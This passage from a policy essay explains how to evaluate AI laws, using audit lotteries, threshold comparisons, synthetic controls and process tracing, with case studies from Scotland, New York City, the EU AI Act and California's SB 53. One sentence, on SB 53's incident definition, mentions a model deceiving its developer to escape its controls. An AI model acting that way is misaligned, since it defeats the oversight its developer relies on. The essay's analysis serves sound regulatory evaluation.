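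Inspectors visited about 80 percent of the winners, and they visited 24 percent of the losers within the next three years. Dividing the effect by the difference between these rates gives a rough correction of 0.03 / (0.80 − 0.24) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent per inspection. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates a 9 percent reduction over five years. The longer period and a different way of handling the losers who were visited later probably explain much of the gap, but the estimates are far apart for one programme with thousands of workplaces.

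Johnson and colleagues also calculated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they would achieve the most, instead of choosing sites at random. But without some random inspections, a regulator has no reliable way to learn where that is. An AI regulator could send most of its auditors where it sees the greatest danger and assign the rest, perhaps a fifth, at random.

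That regulator could copy the lottery, the saved list and the independent measure of harm. It could even start with firms' written answers to its questions. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. If the office has time to examine only some of the answers in depth, it could choose them by lottery.

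It could not match the California study's sample of 818 firms, and even that sample left a wide margin of error. It also would not learn how firms respond to the threat of an audit, which Levine says his method does not measure. Frontier developers watch each other and their regulators closely, so that threat could account for much of the benefit.

### What a lottery can show with six or twelve firms

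The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic involved. The experts who chaired the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice assumed that these duties would cover only 5 to 15 providers. The research group Epoch AI identified 33 models above the threshold in a list that runs to mid-2025. Judging by their names, these models came from 12 developers. Another 22 models might have been above the threshold, so the number of developers may be higher, and it has probably grown since.

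A simple calculation shows how little a lottery among so few firms can prove. Suppose a regulator has six firms and draws three for an audit. The number of ways to choose them is

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

If a regulator picks three of six firms at random to audit, and audits have no effect, the chance that those three improve the most is 1 in 20. An evaluator therefore can't get a one-sided p-value below 0.05, however large the effect.

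| Firms | Audited | Possible draws | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 5 | 252 | 0.004 |
| 12 | 6 | 924 | 0.001 |

Ten firms can be too few even if the smallest possible p-value is low, because that value is only the best case. Suppose firms' safety scores follow a bell curve, and an audit raises a firm's score by one standard deviation, which is a large effect. With six firms, the best case, in which all three audited firms outscore all three others, would happen only about 26 percent of the time. With twelve firms, the evaluator would have about an even chance of getting a p-value below 0.05. Raising that chance to the usual target of 80 percent would take about 26 firms.

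A good baseline improves the chance of detecting an effect more than a few extra firms would. If earlier data show a correlation of 0.9 between firms' scores in one year and the next, the evaluator can subtract the predictable part of each score and examine the rest. The unexplained spread shrinks to √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44 of its former size, so the same audit effect is easier to detect. With six firms, the chance of a perfect separation rises from 26 to about 72 percent. That is optimistic, because few indicators of AI safety have been stable enough to give such a correlation.

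Pairing similar firms before the draw, as the London researchers did with their wards, can weaken the statistical test when there are only a few firms. Twenty pairs allow more than a million different draws, but three pairs allow only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.125.

### Drawing lots for releases, notices or sites

One way around the shortage of firms is to randomize something more numerous, such as model releases. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A regulator could draw lots before each release to decide whether outsiders test the model for two weeks or six.

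Releases from the same company are not independent, however. Three companies (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) account for 19 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. If a lottery picks whole companies and evaluators then count models, they should divide the number of models by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of models per company and ρ is the correlation between models from the same company. With 33 models from 12 companies and a correlation of 0.5, that leaves the equivalent of about 18 independent models, or fewer because some companies have many more models than others. Drawing lots within each company avoids this problem, but a safeguard that engineers build for a release with long testing will probably appear in the next release as well.

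A more practical lottery could use the notices in the imagined incident reporting scheme. Suppose the public body sends 12 notices a year, each to 11 developers, which gives 132 chances for a developer to adopt a fix. Every developer gets every notice at once, but the body draws lots to decide which ones also get a visit from an engineer who helps with the fix. This avoids the ethical problem of keeping a warning from someone who needs it. The UK government calls the approach randomising encouragement.

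If visits raise the share of fixes adopted from 40 to 60 percent, the body needs about 190 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At 132 cases a year, that takes about 17 months. The result would show whether the visits work, but not whether the reporting law does. The body could still use it to decide how to spend its staff's time, and could start the next lottery as soon as the first ended.

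Another option is to compare sites, especially for security. A company with eight data centres could let an auditor choose four at random for a surprise check and then compare how all eight perform in a later break-in test.

### Starting at different times

Politicians who won't exempt any firm may still accept that some firms start earlier than others. If six firms start on six different dates in random order, the evaluator can check whether improvements follow the same order. There are 720 possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value falls from 0.05 to 1/720, or about 0.001.

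This design could work for the White House Accord, since its six companies share a deadline for hiring auditors but not for the audits themselves. The administration could set the order by lottery and start one audit a month from January to June. Qualified auditors are probably scarce, so some companies may have to wait anyway, and a lottery is a fairer way to decide which ones than first come, first served.

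Once officials have drawn the order, they have to keep to it. If they bring a company forward because it has just had an accident, its figures will probably improve after the audit through regression to the mean, and evaluators will attribute the improvement to the audit. An emergency audit may still be the right decision, in which case evaluators should record it and analyse the company according to its original date.

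If three new firms were drawn every quarter, a firm audited in the first quarter could not serve as an unaudited firm in the second, because the benefit of a single California inspection lasted at least five years. Redrawing would therefore not bring the extra gain that the 20⁴ = 160,000 possible sequences over four quarters might suggest.

### Comparing changes

Where there is no lottery, evaluators can compare how much two groups changed:

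Effect = (change among covered firms) − (change among other firms)

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group subject to the policy with the change in a group that is not. The groups can start from different levels, provided they would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Nobody can confirm that directly, but several measurements from before the policy show whether the groups were changing in parallel then. One earlier measurement is not enough to show a trend.

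Voluntary schemes can produce a false trend. Levine describes a federal programme that recognises workplaces for good safety records and admits only those with injury rates below their industry's average. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods, which are useless. Two years later, some firms have fewer injuries by luck, and only they can join. Members will then have low and improved injury rates, although the programme did not cause the improvement. Levine recommends counting the firms that tried the methods and failed to qualify. For an AI pledge, officials would need to record which companies considered signing and what each was doing at the time.

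A sudden rule in one country allows a cleaner comparison. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days of the block and then recovered.

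Hardly anyone expected the ban, so programmers had no time to prepare. Even so, the result depended on what the researchers measured. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they used daily data on more than 36,000 users and added measures of quality. This time, less experienced Italians produced more and better code for a short while after the ban, and experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. A study with a clean comparison can still mislead if its outcome measure is poor or partial, especially when the effect lasts only days.

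### Either side of a threshold

A law that applies above a threshold lets researchers compare cases just above the threshold with cases just below it, if they are otherwise alike. For instance, the US programme for hazardous workplaces put those with injury rates above a cut-off on its main inspection list, so researchers could compare workplaces just above the cut-off with those just below it.

The same method would be hard to apply to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP because few models lie near it. Epoch AI lists only nine with estimated training compute between one and two times the threshold. Its estimates from test scores are also off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so evaluators could easily put a model on the wrong side. Developers know the true figures, and the law could require all of them to report these figures and the same safety indicators for models at or above perhaps a fifth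 of the threshold.

Firms can also deliberately stay just below a threshold. A developer that wants to avoid the extra duties could stop training at 0.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies that dislike regulation would then be overrepresented just below the threshold, and evaluators comparing models on either side would mistake differences in attitude for effects of the law. Evaluators can check for this by counting the models in narrow bands of training compute. If there are two models in each of the lower bands, nine in the band just below the threshold and none in the band just above it, developers have probably adjusted their training to stay under it.

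Legislators can prevent such clustering by applying the first year's duties to models that developers had finished training before anyone proposed the threshold, because developers can no longer change how much computation went into those models. The comparison will be valid for only one year, and it measures the effect only on models near the threshold. The most powerful models, which worry legislators most, are far above it. Grok-3, for example, was trained with an estimated 46 times as much computation as the threshold.

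### Building a comparison from other countries or from the past

When one country adopts a rule and no other single country resembles it, evaluators can build a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other countries whose combined figures matched that country's before the rule. For example, if a mixture of 60 percent Spain and 40 percent Poland matched Italy's internet use before Italy banned ChatGPT, the same mixture can be used afterwards to estimate what Italy's use would have been without the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky used this method to study searches for tools that bypass internet blocks and use of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Both rose in Italy after the ban, so many Italians may have bypassed the block and kept using ChatGPT.

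To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, evaluators pretend that each comparison country adopted the rule, one at a time, and measure the gap that appears. With 19 comparison countries, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 20, or 0.05. If evaluators build a synthetic control for one AI developer from 11 others, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 12, or about 0.083, so the result can't be significant at the usual 0.05 level.

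Frontier developers also tend to sell much the same models everywhere. If a European rule makes a company add a safeguard to its model worldwide, users in Canada benefit too, and a synthetic Europe built partly from Canadian data will show no difference from the real one. The method suits rules with local effects, such as a ban on a product or a duty on hospitals that use AI.

When a law covers every firm from the same day, evaluators may only be able to compare the results with the past. In an interrupted time series, they project the earlier trend forwards and compare it with what happened. This works when the figures are stable, but AI's rarely are. Suppose there were 50, 100 and 200 incidents in the three years before a law and 300 in the year after. Evaluators could not tell from three years of data whether to project a straight line or continued doubling. A straight line fitted to those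 years predicts 267 incidents, which would suggest that the law made things worse, whereas continued doubling predicts 400, which would suggest that the law prevented a quarter of them.

Monthly figures over several years would help, and evaluators should publish their projection method before the law takes effect. They should also track an outcome the law does not affect. For example, a law on help with biological weapons should reduce dangerous answers about viruses but not change the rate of offensive jokes. If both fall, a general improvement in the models is a more likely cause than the law.

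### When other firms copy or prepare

Each of these designs depends on a comparison group that behaves as if there were no policy. AI developers are unlikely to behave that way, because they hire each other's engineers, read each other's publications and share contractors. If audits lead three firms to fix 30 percent more faults, and the other three copy half of the improvement, evaluators will observe a difference in improvement of only 15 percentage points. Copying usually makes a policy look weaker than it is, so finding no difference between audited and unaudited firms is poor evidence that audits don't work. To estimate how much was copied, evaluators can ask the unaudited firms what they changed, when, and where they got the idea.

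Firms may also respond before a policy starts. A company that expects strict testing from September may release a model in July to avoid it. Fewer releases would then happen in the autumn, and a careless evaluator would conclude that the law had stopped some of them, when it had only moved them to the summer. A monthly chart of releases that begins before the first public consultation would show the earlier rise. In a staggered scheme, a company that knows its audit is due in June may instead put off repairs until the auditor can help with them. The waiting firms then look worse than they would have without the scheme, which makes the audits seem more effective than they are.

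### Tracing the cause of a single decision

Even with no usable comparison group, evaluators can investigate why one company made one decision. In process tracing, they work like detectives, looking for evidence that would probably exist if the policy had caused the decision and probably would not exist otherwise. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four kinds of test:

- **Hoop test:** the evidence almost has to be there if the policy was the cause, so its absence is damaging. Its presence proves little.
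- **Smoking-gun test:** the evidence would hardly ever exist without the policy's influence, so finding it is strong support. Its absence proves little.
- **Doubly decisive test:** the evidence is almost certain if the policy was the cause and very unlikely otherwise, so the result settles the matter either way.
- **Straw in the wind:** the evidence is only slightly likelier under one explanation, so it shifts the balance a little.

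Probabilities make the reasoning explicit. Suppose a developer tests a model under the imagined law on biological weapons, then postpones the release by six weeks and adds a safeguard. The law may have caused the delay, or the developer may have waited anyway because it was short of computing capacity. An evaluator who considers both equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 1. For each piece of evidence, the evaluator multiplies the odds by the probability of finding it if the law caused the delay, divided by the probability of finding it if the law did not.

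| Evidence found | Probability if the law was the cause | Probability if not | Ratio | Updated probability that the law was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test result reached executives before they decided | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 66% |
| Minutes record that the company could not lawfully release the model without a fix | 0.40 | 0.04 | 10 | 95% |
| A schedule from two months earlier already had the later date | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 83% |

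The test result's timing is a hoop test. If the result had reached executives only after their decision, the probability would have dropped from 50 to 9 percent. The remark in the minutes is a smoking gun. If the evaluator had searched for such a remark and found none, the probability would have fallen only from 66 to 54 percent, because executives often leave their reasons out of minutes. The old schedule counts against the law as the cause, but it doesn't outweigh the minutes.

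The final probability depends on the estimates used to calculate it. A sceptic who began at 20 percent would end at 54 percent on the same evidence. Evaluators should also be suspicious of the minutes, because a company that wants to seem law-abiding could write them for an evaluator to find. If the chance of such a remark without the law's influence is 0.20 instead of 0.04, the final probability falls from 83 to 49 percent. The multiplication also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, so minutes and a press release by the same lawyer should count as one piece of evidence.

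Two evaluators should therefore write down their probabilities separately before opening the company's files. A law could require developers to keep dated release schedules and records of decisions so that these files exist. Evaluators could trace every delayed release at a dozen companies to estimate how often the law had changed a decision. They would need other evidence to determine whether the changed decisions reduced harm.

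### Contribution analysis and predictions in advance

Process tracing suits a decision that a few people made on a known date. A gradual change, such as a fall in repeat incidents across the industry, has many causes, so it may make no sense to ask which one was responsible. Evaluators can instead use contribution analysis, which John Mayne developed at Canada's national audit office around 2000, to judge whether the policy was one of the causes that mattered. They set out the theory of change, collect evidence on each step, write an account of what the policy contributed and consider what else could explain the result. They then look for more evidence where critics find the account weakest. The UK government suggests the method for changes that happen alongside others in a complex system, and notes that theory-based methods are not designed to measure impact precisely.

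Suppose repeat incidents fall by 30 percent after the reporting duty begins. Better models and more demanding customers could explain some of the drop, but they should reduce all kinds of incident, whereas notices should mainly reduce the kinds they describe. The notices probably contributed if incidents from the faults they describe fall by half while other incidents barely change, but there is little reason to credit them if both fall by 30 percent.

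As with realist evaluation, an evaluator can make contribution analysis fit almost any result. Agencies often commission such studies of their own programmes, and "the policy was one of several factors" is a comfortable conclusion for them. Agencies should have to say beforehand which results would mean that the policy had contributed nothing.

Precise predictions can produce strong evidence from only a few firms. Suppose a notice describes a fault that twelve developers share, and the law's supporters predict that several will fix it within two weeks. If the notice has no effect and each developer fixes the fault at a random time in the year, a given developer has a 2/52 chance, or about 4 percent, of fixing it in those two weeks. The chance that at least three of the twelve do so is just under 1 percent. Three repairs in those two weeks would therefore be persuasive evidence that the notice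 had an effect, even if the other nine developers did nothing in that time.

The calculation treats the developers as independent, but news of the original incident could have prompted all three to make repairs. For minor faults, the public body could deal with this by waiting a random number of weeks before sending each notice. If the repairs come soon after the notices rather than soon after the news, the notices are more likely to have caused them.

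Predictions are most useful when the law's opponents make them too. Supporters might expect 60 percent of affected developers to adopt a fix within 60 days, while critics expect 20 percent. Officials should publish both forecasts, with the definitions they use and the date when someone will check them. Supporters would then find it hard to present a result of 25 percent as an encouraging start.

### Why studies of digital rules mostly find costs

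Economists have used several of these designs to study digital rules, and many of the best-known results concern the rules' economic costs. The Italian studies measured programmers' output, but not whether the ban protected personal data or kept children away from unsuitable answers, which were among the authority's reasons for imposing it.

The same is true of a prominent study of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared because of the law, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Using an economic model of the market, the researchers estimated that the law would reduce the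 benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run, not counting the value of better privacy.

Some of the vanished apps may have misused people's data, and the law was partly meant to remove apps like that. An app store's records show that an app has gone, but not how many people would have lost money or had their location sold if it had stayed. The drawbacks of a digital rule usually show up quickly in data that companies already collect, while the benefits are spread among people who never learn that the rule protected them.

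A law on frontier AI would have the same problem in a worse form. Within months, an economist could estimate how long the law had delayed releases and how many staff had moved to compliance. But if the law prevented an epidemic, there would be no data to show it. A legislator who saw precise estimates of the law's burdens and no estimate of its benefits could easily assume the benefits were zero.

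In California, Levine and colleagues avoided this imbalance. They could measure benefits as well as costs because insurers had recorded injuries for their own purposes. Levine estimated, "very approximately", that each inspection saved society $230,000 in medical costs and lost production and earnings over five years, and the same study looked for damage to sales and jobs. Nobody keeps a comparable record of harm from AI, but evaluators can at least use one design to measure both costs and more immediate benefits. If they compare audited and unaudited releases to find out how many weeks an audit adds, they can also count the dangerous faults that developers fixed in the same releases during those weeks.

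## Writing baselines, data access and review into the law

Most of these designs depend on officials preparing before a policy starts, such as by saving a list of eligible firms or collecting a year of data. A promise to prepare can lapse when a minister leaves or a budget shrinks, so it is safer to require the preparation by law. The table shows seven clauses that would do this for the hypothetical duty to report AI incidents.

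| Clause | What it could require | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective with a measure | Fewer repeat incidents per million agent tasks | Sponsors choose a flattering measure afterwards |
| Baseline period | Each developer's incident log for the year before officials published the bill | Evaluators have no earlier figures, or only ones that companies had already begun to improve |
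| Fixed format | One form for everybody, an archive of old reports, and a signed statement when there is nothing to report | Nobody can compare companies, or tell silence from safety |
| Access to confidential data | Evaluators may read full reports in a secure room and publish totals | Evaluators see only what companies choose to release |
| Named evaluator with a budget | The national audit office, with money set aside for five years | The regulator judges itself, or nobody does the work |
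| Review date | A report to parliament after four years | The findings arrive after the decision |
| Expiry unless renewed | The duty ends after five years unless parliament votes to keep it | A useless law continues because nobody gets round to repealing it |

The baseline clause is the easiest to undermine. A developer that learns in March that a bill would require last year's logs could delete them before the bill passes in November. Officials could ask every developer to leave a sealed copy of its logs with an auditor on the day they publish the bill. Officials couldn't compel this until the law passed, but they could record which developers refused.

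### Scotland's minimum price for alcohol

Since May 2018, licensed alcohol sellers in Scotland have had to charge at least a set amount per unit, initially 50 pence. A unit is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol, so a 70-centilitre bottle of whisky at 40 percent, which contains 28 units, had to cost at least £14.

The Scottish Parliament's *Alcohol (Minimum Pricing) (Scotland) Act 2012* contains two of the seven clauses in full. The minimum price would expire after six years unless, during the sixth year, ministers proposed an order to continue it and Parliament approved. Ministers also had to report on the policy's effects as soon as practicable after the fifth year. The report had to cover effects on the aims of Scottish licensing law, which include public health and preventing crime, on different groups of people, and on companies that make or sell alcohol. Ministers had to consult those companies,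 so opponents of the policy had a formal say in the review.

The Act did not name an evaluator or set a budget, a baseline or a target. The government filled most of these gaps by giving the evaluation to its public health agency. *Evaluation of Minimum Unit Pricing of Alcohol* (Beeston, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) describes the agency's plan. The plan starts from a theory of change in which shops comply, cheap strong drinks rise in price, people buy and drink less, and harm falls. Nineteen studies covered these steps and possible side effects, such as people spending less on food or switching to other drugs.

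A court challenge delayed the policy until 2018, which gave researchers more time to prepare. One team interviewed people in treatment for alcohol problems in Scotland and northern England during the six months before the policy took effect. Other studies used records that hospitals and registrars already kept.

The most important of these, *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations* (Wyper, Mackay and colleagues, 2023), compared monthly deaths and hospital stays wholly due to alcohol in Scotland with those in England, which had no minimum price. The researchers used data from 76 months before the minimum price took effect and 32 months after, and they published their analysis plan in advance.

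The policy reduced deaths by an estimated 13.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 18.4 percent), or about 156 deaths a year. Hospital stays fell by an estimated 4.1 percent, but the interval runs from a fall of 8.3 percent to a rise of 0.3 percent.

The researchers then tested how robust the result was. When they set the policy's start date six months early, the apparent fall in deaths shrank to 2.1 percent, which chance could easily explain. The estimate for deaths hardly changed when they replaced England with its north-east, its north-west, or an unrelated group of diseases. For hospital stays, the same substitutions gave results from a fall of 2.8 percent to a rise of 2.9 percent, so that finding is much weaker.

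The results can also be checked against a 2016 forecast, in which modellers predicted that a 50 pence minimum price would cut drinking by 3.5 percent and, after 20 years, prevent more than 120 deaths and 2,000 hospital admissions a year. Alcohol sales fell by about 3 percent, close to the prediction. Wyper and colleagues estimated that the policy was already preventing more deaths a year than the forecast for year 20, but only 411 hospital stays a year, far fewer than forecast. The comparison is rough because the forecast and the study may not cover quite the same illnesses.

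Among the unwelcome findings, hospital stays for acute problems such as alcohol poisoning may have risen by about 10 percent, though chance could explain this. Possible reasons are that some people ate less to afford alcohol or switched from cider to spirits. *The impact of Scotland's minimum unit pricing for alcohol policy on people accessing services for alcohol dependence* reports on the 706 people in treatment. The share in Scotland whose alcohol cost them less than 50 pence a unit on average dropped from 60.6 to 6.3 percent, so the policy clearly affected the prices they paid. But how much they drank did not change significantly.

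### The dispute over the Scottish results

In July 2023 Sandesh Gulhane, a Conservative member of the Scottish Parliament, asked the UK's statistics watchdog to review the agency's final report. He argued in *Letter from Sandesh Gulhane MSP to Sir Robert Chote* that the report and its publicity significantly overstated the policy's health impact. Alcohol Focus Scotland's *Health experts share concerns about complaint made on MUP evaluation* (2023) reports that a group of health experts replied in *The Lancet* that the complaint gave the impression of trying to undermine the policy.

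The UK Statistics Authority found the final report clear and impartial but criticised the publicity. The government had said in a press release that evidence from 40 publications showed the policy was reducing harm. Only eight of the 40 dealt with health, and only one of those, by Wyper and colleagues, found a measurable benefit. The other seven gave no consistent evidence of an effect on outcomes such as ambulance callouts and emergency department visits. The press release also left out the uncertainty in the estimates. The government and the agency corrected their summaries.

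A review clause could prevent some of this by requiring any official summary to give the range of each estimate and the number of studies behind it. It could also keep the evaluator out of the political decision. When the results came out, a director of Public Health Scotland said in the agency's *Minimum unit pricing reduces alcohol-related harm to health* that "we support the continuation of MUP beyond April 2024". The agency may have reached that view because of the evidence, but a sceptic could reasonably wonder whether it would have been as ready to publish a failure. The Scottish Government also funded the study of deaths, although Wyper and colleagues say it had no role in the design or analysis.

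The Act also had no provisions on data, which made it harder to evaluate. Beeston and colleagues report that too few suitable figures were available for the compliance study because of data protection law and local authorities' other priorities. A clause requiring the authorities to hand over inspection records would probably have solved this.

Setting the review at five years proved sensible. The study of deaths used data up to December 2020 and came out in March 2023, 27 months later. With the same delay, a review after three years would have had only nine months of data on deaths. Legislators writing AI laws may not want to wait five years, but an earlier review would need indicators that are available sooner.

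Parliament renewed the policy in April 2024. Holmes, Morris and colleagues note in *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol* (2026) that the government raised the price to 65 pence that September, and that a minimum price has to rise with inflation to stay effective. The 2012 Act did not link the price to inflation, so the policy researchers evaluated had been weakening every year. The reach of an AI law with a fixed threshold for computing power also changes, because more models cross the threshold each year.

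### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 has been in force since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must get an independent audit for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit reports an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

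The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. It can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same software. If a company says that interviews count for 60 percent of its decision and the score for 40, it doesn't need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how it makes decisions.

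In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The share of covered employers that had published an audit could have been anywhere from under 5 percent, if the law covered all 391, to 100 percent, if it covered only those 18, and nothing in the public record could narrow that range.

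Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They list seven reasons why a report might be missing, including that the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, is still looking for an auditor, or has an audit and is hiding it. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in the city, which could be an effect of the law that a count of published audits would not show.

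The published audits were probably not typical. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial reason to do this, because the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help someone win a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more.

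The audits also had no fixed format, so some were web pages and others were slides. Because the city keeps no central collection, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits for *Auditing the Audits*. Employers or auditors often posted the new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier figures. Anyone who had not saved a copy could no longer check whether a tool had become fairer.

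Enforcement was weak as well. The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these companies came from lists of employers that had already published something. The 17 potential problems therefore can't be used to estimate how many other employers are breaking the law.

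The city relied on complaints to find violations. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department in charge had received few. Mayuga also said the department lacked expertise in AI or discrimination, and that the city had given it no new resources to compensate. When state auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 percent never reached the department. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them is also unlikely to complain.

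The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted most of their recommendations but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. Sources disagree on whether it has the power to look for such violations. Wright and colleagues say the law doesn't let it investigate proactively, while the state auditors say it may enforce the law proactively.

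Wright and colleagues would define coverage by what a tool does, requiring an audit of any software that turns an applicant's data into a score or ranking. Another remedy would keep the current definition but require every employer with such software to file one line stating whether it claims an exemption and why. Suppose 200 employers claim an exemption, and inspectors check 40 of them at random and reject ten claims. The city could then estimate that about 50 of the 200 are breaking the law, give or take 25.

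The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how these tools affect employees. The study will lack audit figures from before July 2023 for most tools, because Local Law 144 did not require them.

### The EU's monitoring plan and its review article

The EU planned from the beginning to evaluate its AI Act. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the first draft, ends with a section on monitoring. Under its plan, companies would tell national authorities about serious incidents and breaches of fundamental rights. For each field of use, such as recruitment, the authorities would then report the number of cases, the cases as a share of AI applications in use, and the share of citizens affected. The two shares would adjust for growth in the use of AI.

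The plan classes incidents as a "negative indicator", meaning that a lower value is a better outcome. Better reporting would therefore count as failure, because it raises the number of recorded incidents. The plan also classes product recalls, which it uses to measure enforcement, as a negative indicator, so a country whose inspectors never recalled anything would get a perfect score on that measure.

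The baseline is also incomplete. The Commission surveyed companies' use of AI in spring 2020, so it can measure whether the Act has slowed adoption, but it planned no equivalent survey of incidents. Like the studies of digital rules in the previous section, an evaluation using this baseline would be better at finding drawbacks than benefits.

The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 has a long review clause, Article 112, but it does not include the incident rates.

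| | Plan of 2021 | Article 112 as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Incidents, recalls, investment, use of AI, trust and conflicting national laws | National authorities' resources, penalties, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market, among other things |
| Baseline | A survey of AI use, with none for incidents | None |
| Evaluator | The Commission | The Commission, with information from national authorities on request |
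| First full review | Five years after the rules apply | By August 2029, then every four years |
| Expiry | None | None |

Most of the items listed in Article 112 belong to the early steps of a logic model. The Commission can look beyond these steps, since it must also take account of effects on health, safety and fundamental rights when it proposes changes, but the article doesn't specify any figures for it to use.

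The Commission would also be evaluating its own work. It drafted the Act, and its AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate that office by August 2028. The article gives outside researchers no right to the data.

Amendments in 2026 made the timing worse by postponing the main duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the date is now August 2028. If the review dates set in 2024 stand, the full evaluation in August 2029 will cover 20 months of experience with the first group and 12 with the second. With even half of Scotland's 27-month delay between data and results, it would have about six months of data for the first group and none for the second.

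The postponement gives the Commission time to fix the baseline. It could survey a random sample of companies in 2027 about the systems they use, the incidents they know of and how they detect them, then repeat the questions two years later. Some companies are already preparing for the Act, so the surveys would miss part of its effect.

### What the American state laws will yield

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check the disclosures.

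SB 53 avoids much of New York City's problem with coverage. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer can argue about how to count its operations, but it can't avoid the law by describing its decisions differently.

| What California requires | Who gets it | When | What an evaluator could learn from it |
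|---|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risks | The public | Reviewed yearly, with major changes published within 30 days | Whether a company changed its written plans after an incident or after a rival did |
| A report on each new frontier model | The public | At release or before | Which risks a large developer says it assessed, and whether outsiders took part |
| Summaries of risks from the developer's own internal use of its models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Whether concerns were known before a model's release |
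| Reports of critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | How long companies take to report, and which kinds of incident recur |
| An anonymised summary of incidents | The governor and legislature | Yearly from January 2027 | The state's total, but not which companies improved |

New York's RAISE Act requires similar disclosures and takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will publish annual reports. Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

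States can use their laws to answer some questions about what companies do. With a few years of incident reports, California could find out whether companies have begun to report faster and whether the same kind of failure keeps coming back. Neither finding would show whether a company had fixed a fault because of someone else's incident, since SB 53 doesn't require developers to say how they responded to incidents at other companies.

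The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen models or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. If a model breaks into another company's database and nobody is hurt, the developer may not have to report it. Nuclear regulators learn from this kind of near-accident. Singer and colleagues say California will need to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

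Null compliance can also occur in incident reporting. A company that files no reports for a year may have had no incidents, failed to notice them, or decided that they fell outside the definition. A signed yearly statement would help, especially if it listed the borderline cases that the company had considered and decided not to report.

Comparisons between states will be of little use, even though California's law started a year before New York's, because much the same companies are subject to both. By the time New York's law takes effect, they will have spent a year complying with California's. The two offices could still help evaluators by agreeing on one reporting form. Otherwise a company may report the same event under two definitions, and anyone who adds up the states' totals will count it twice.

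### Trade secrets, security, cost and the risk of expiry

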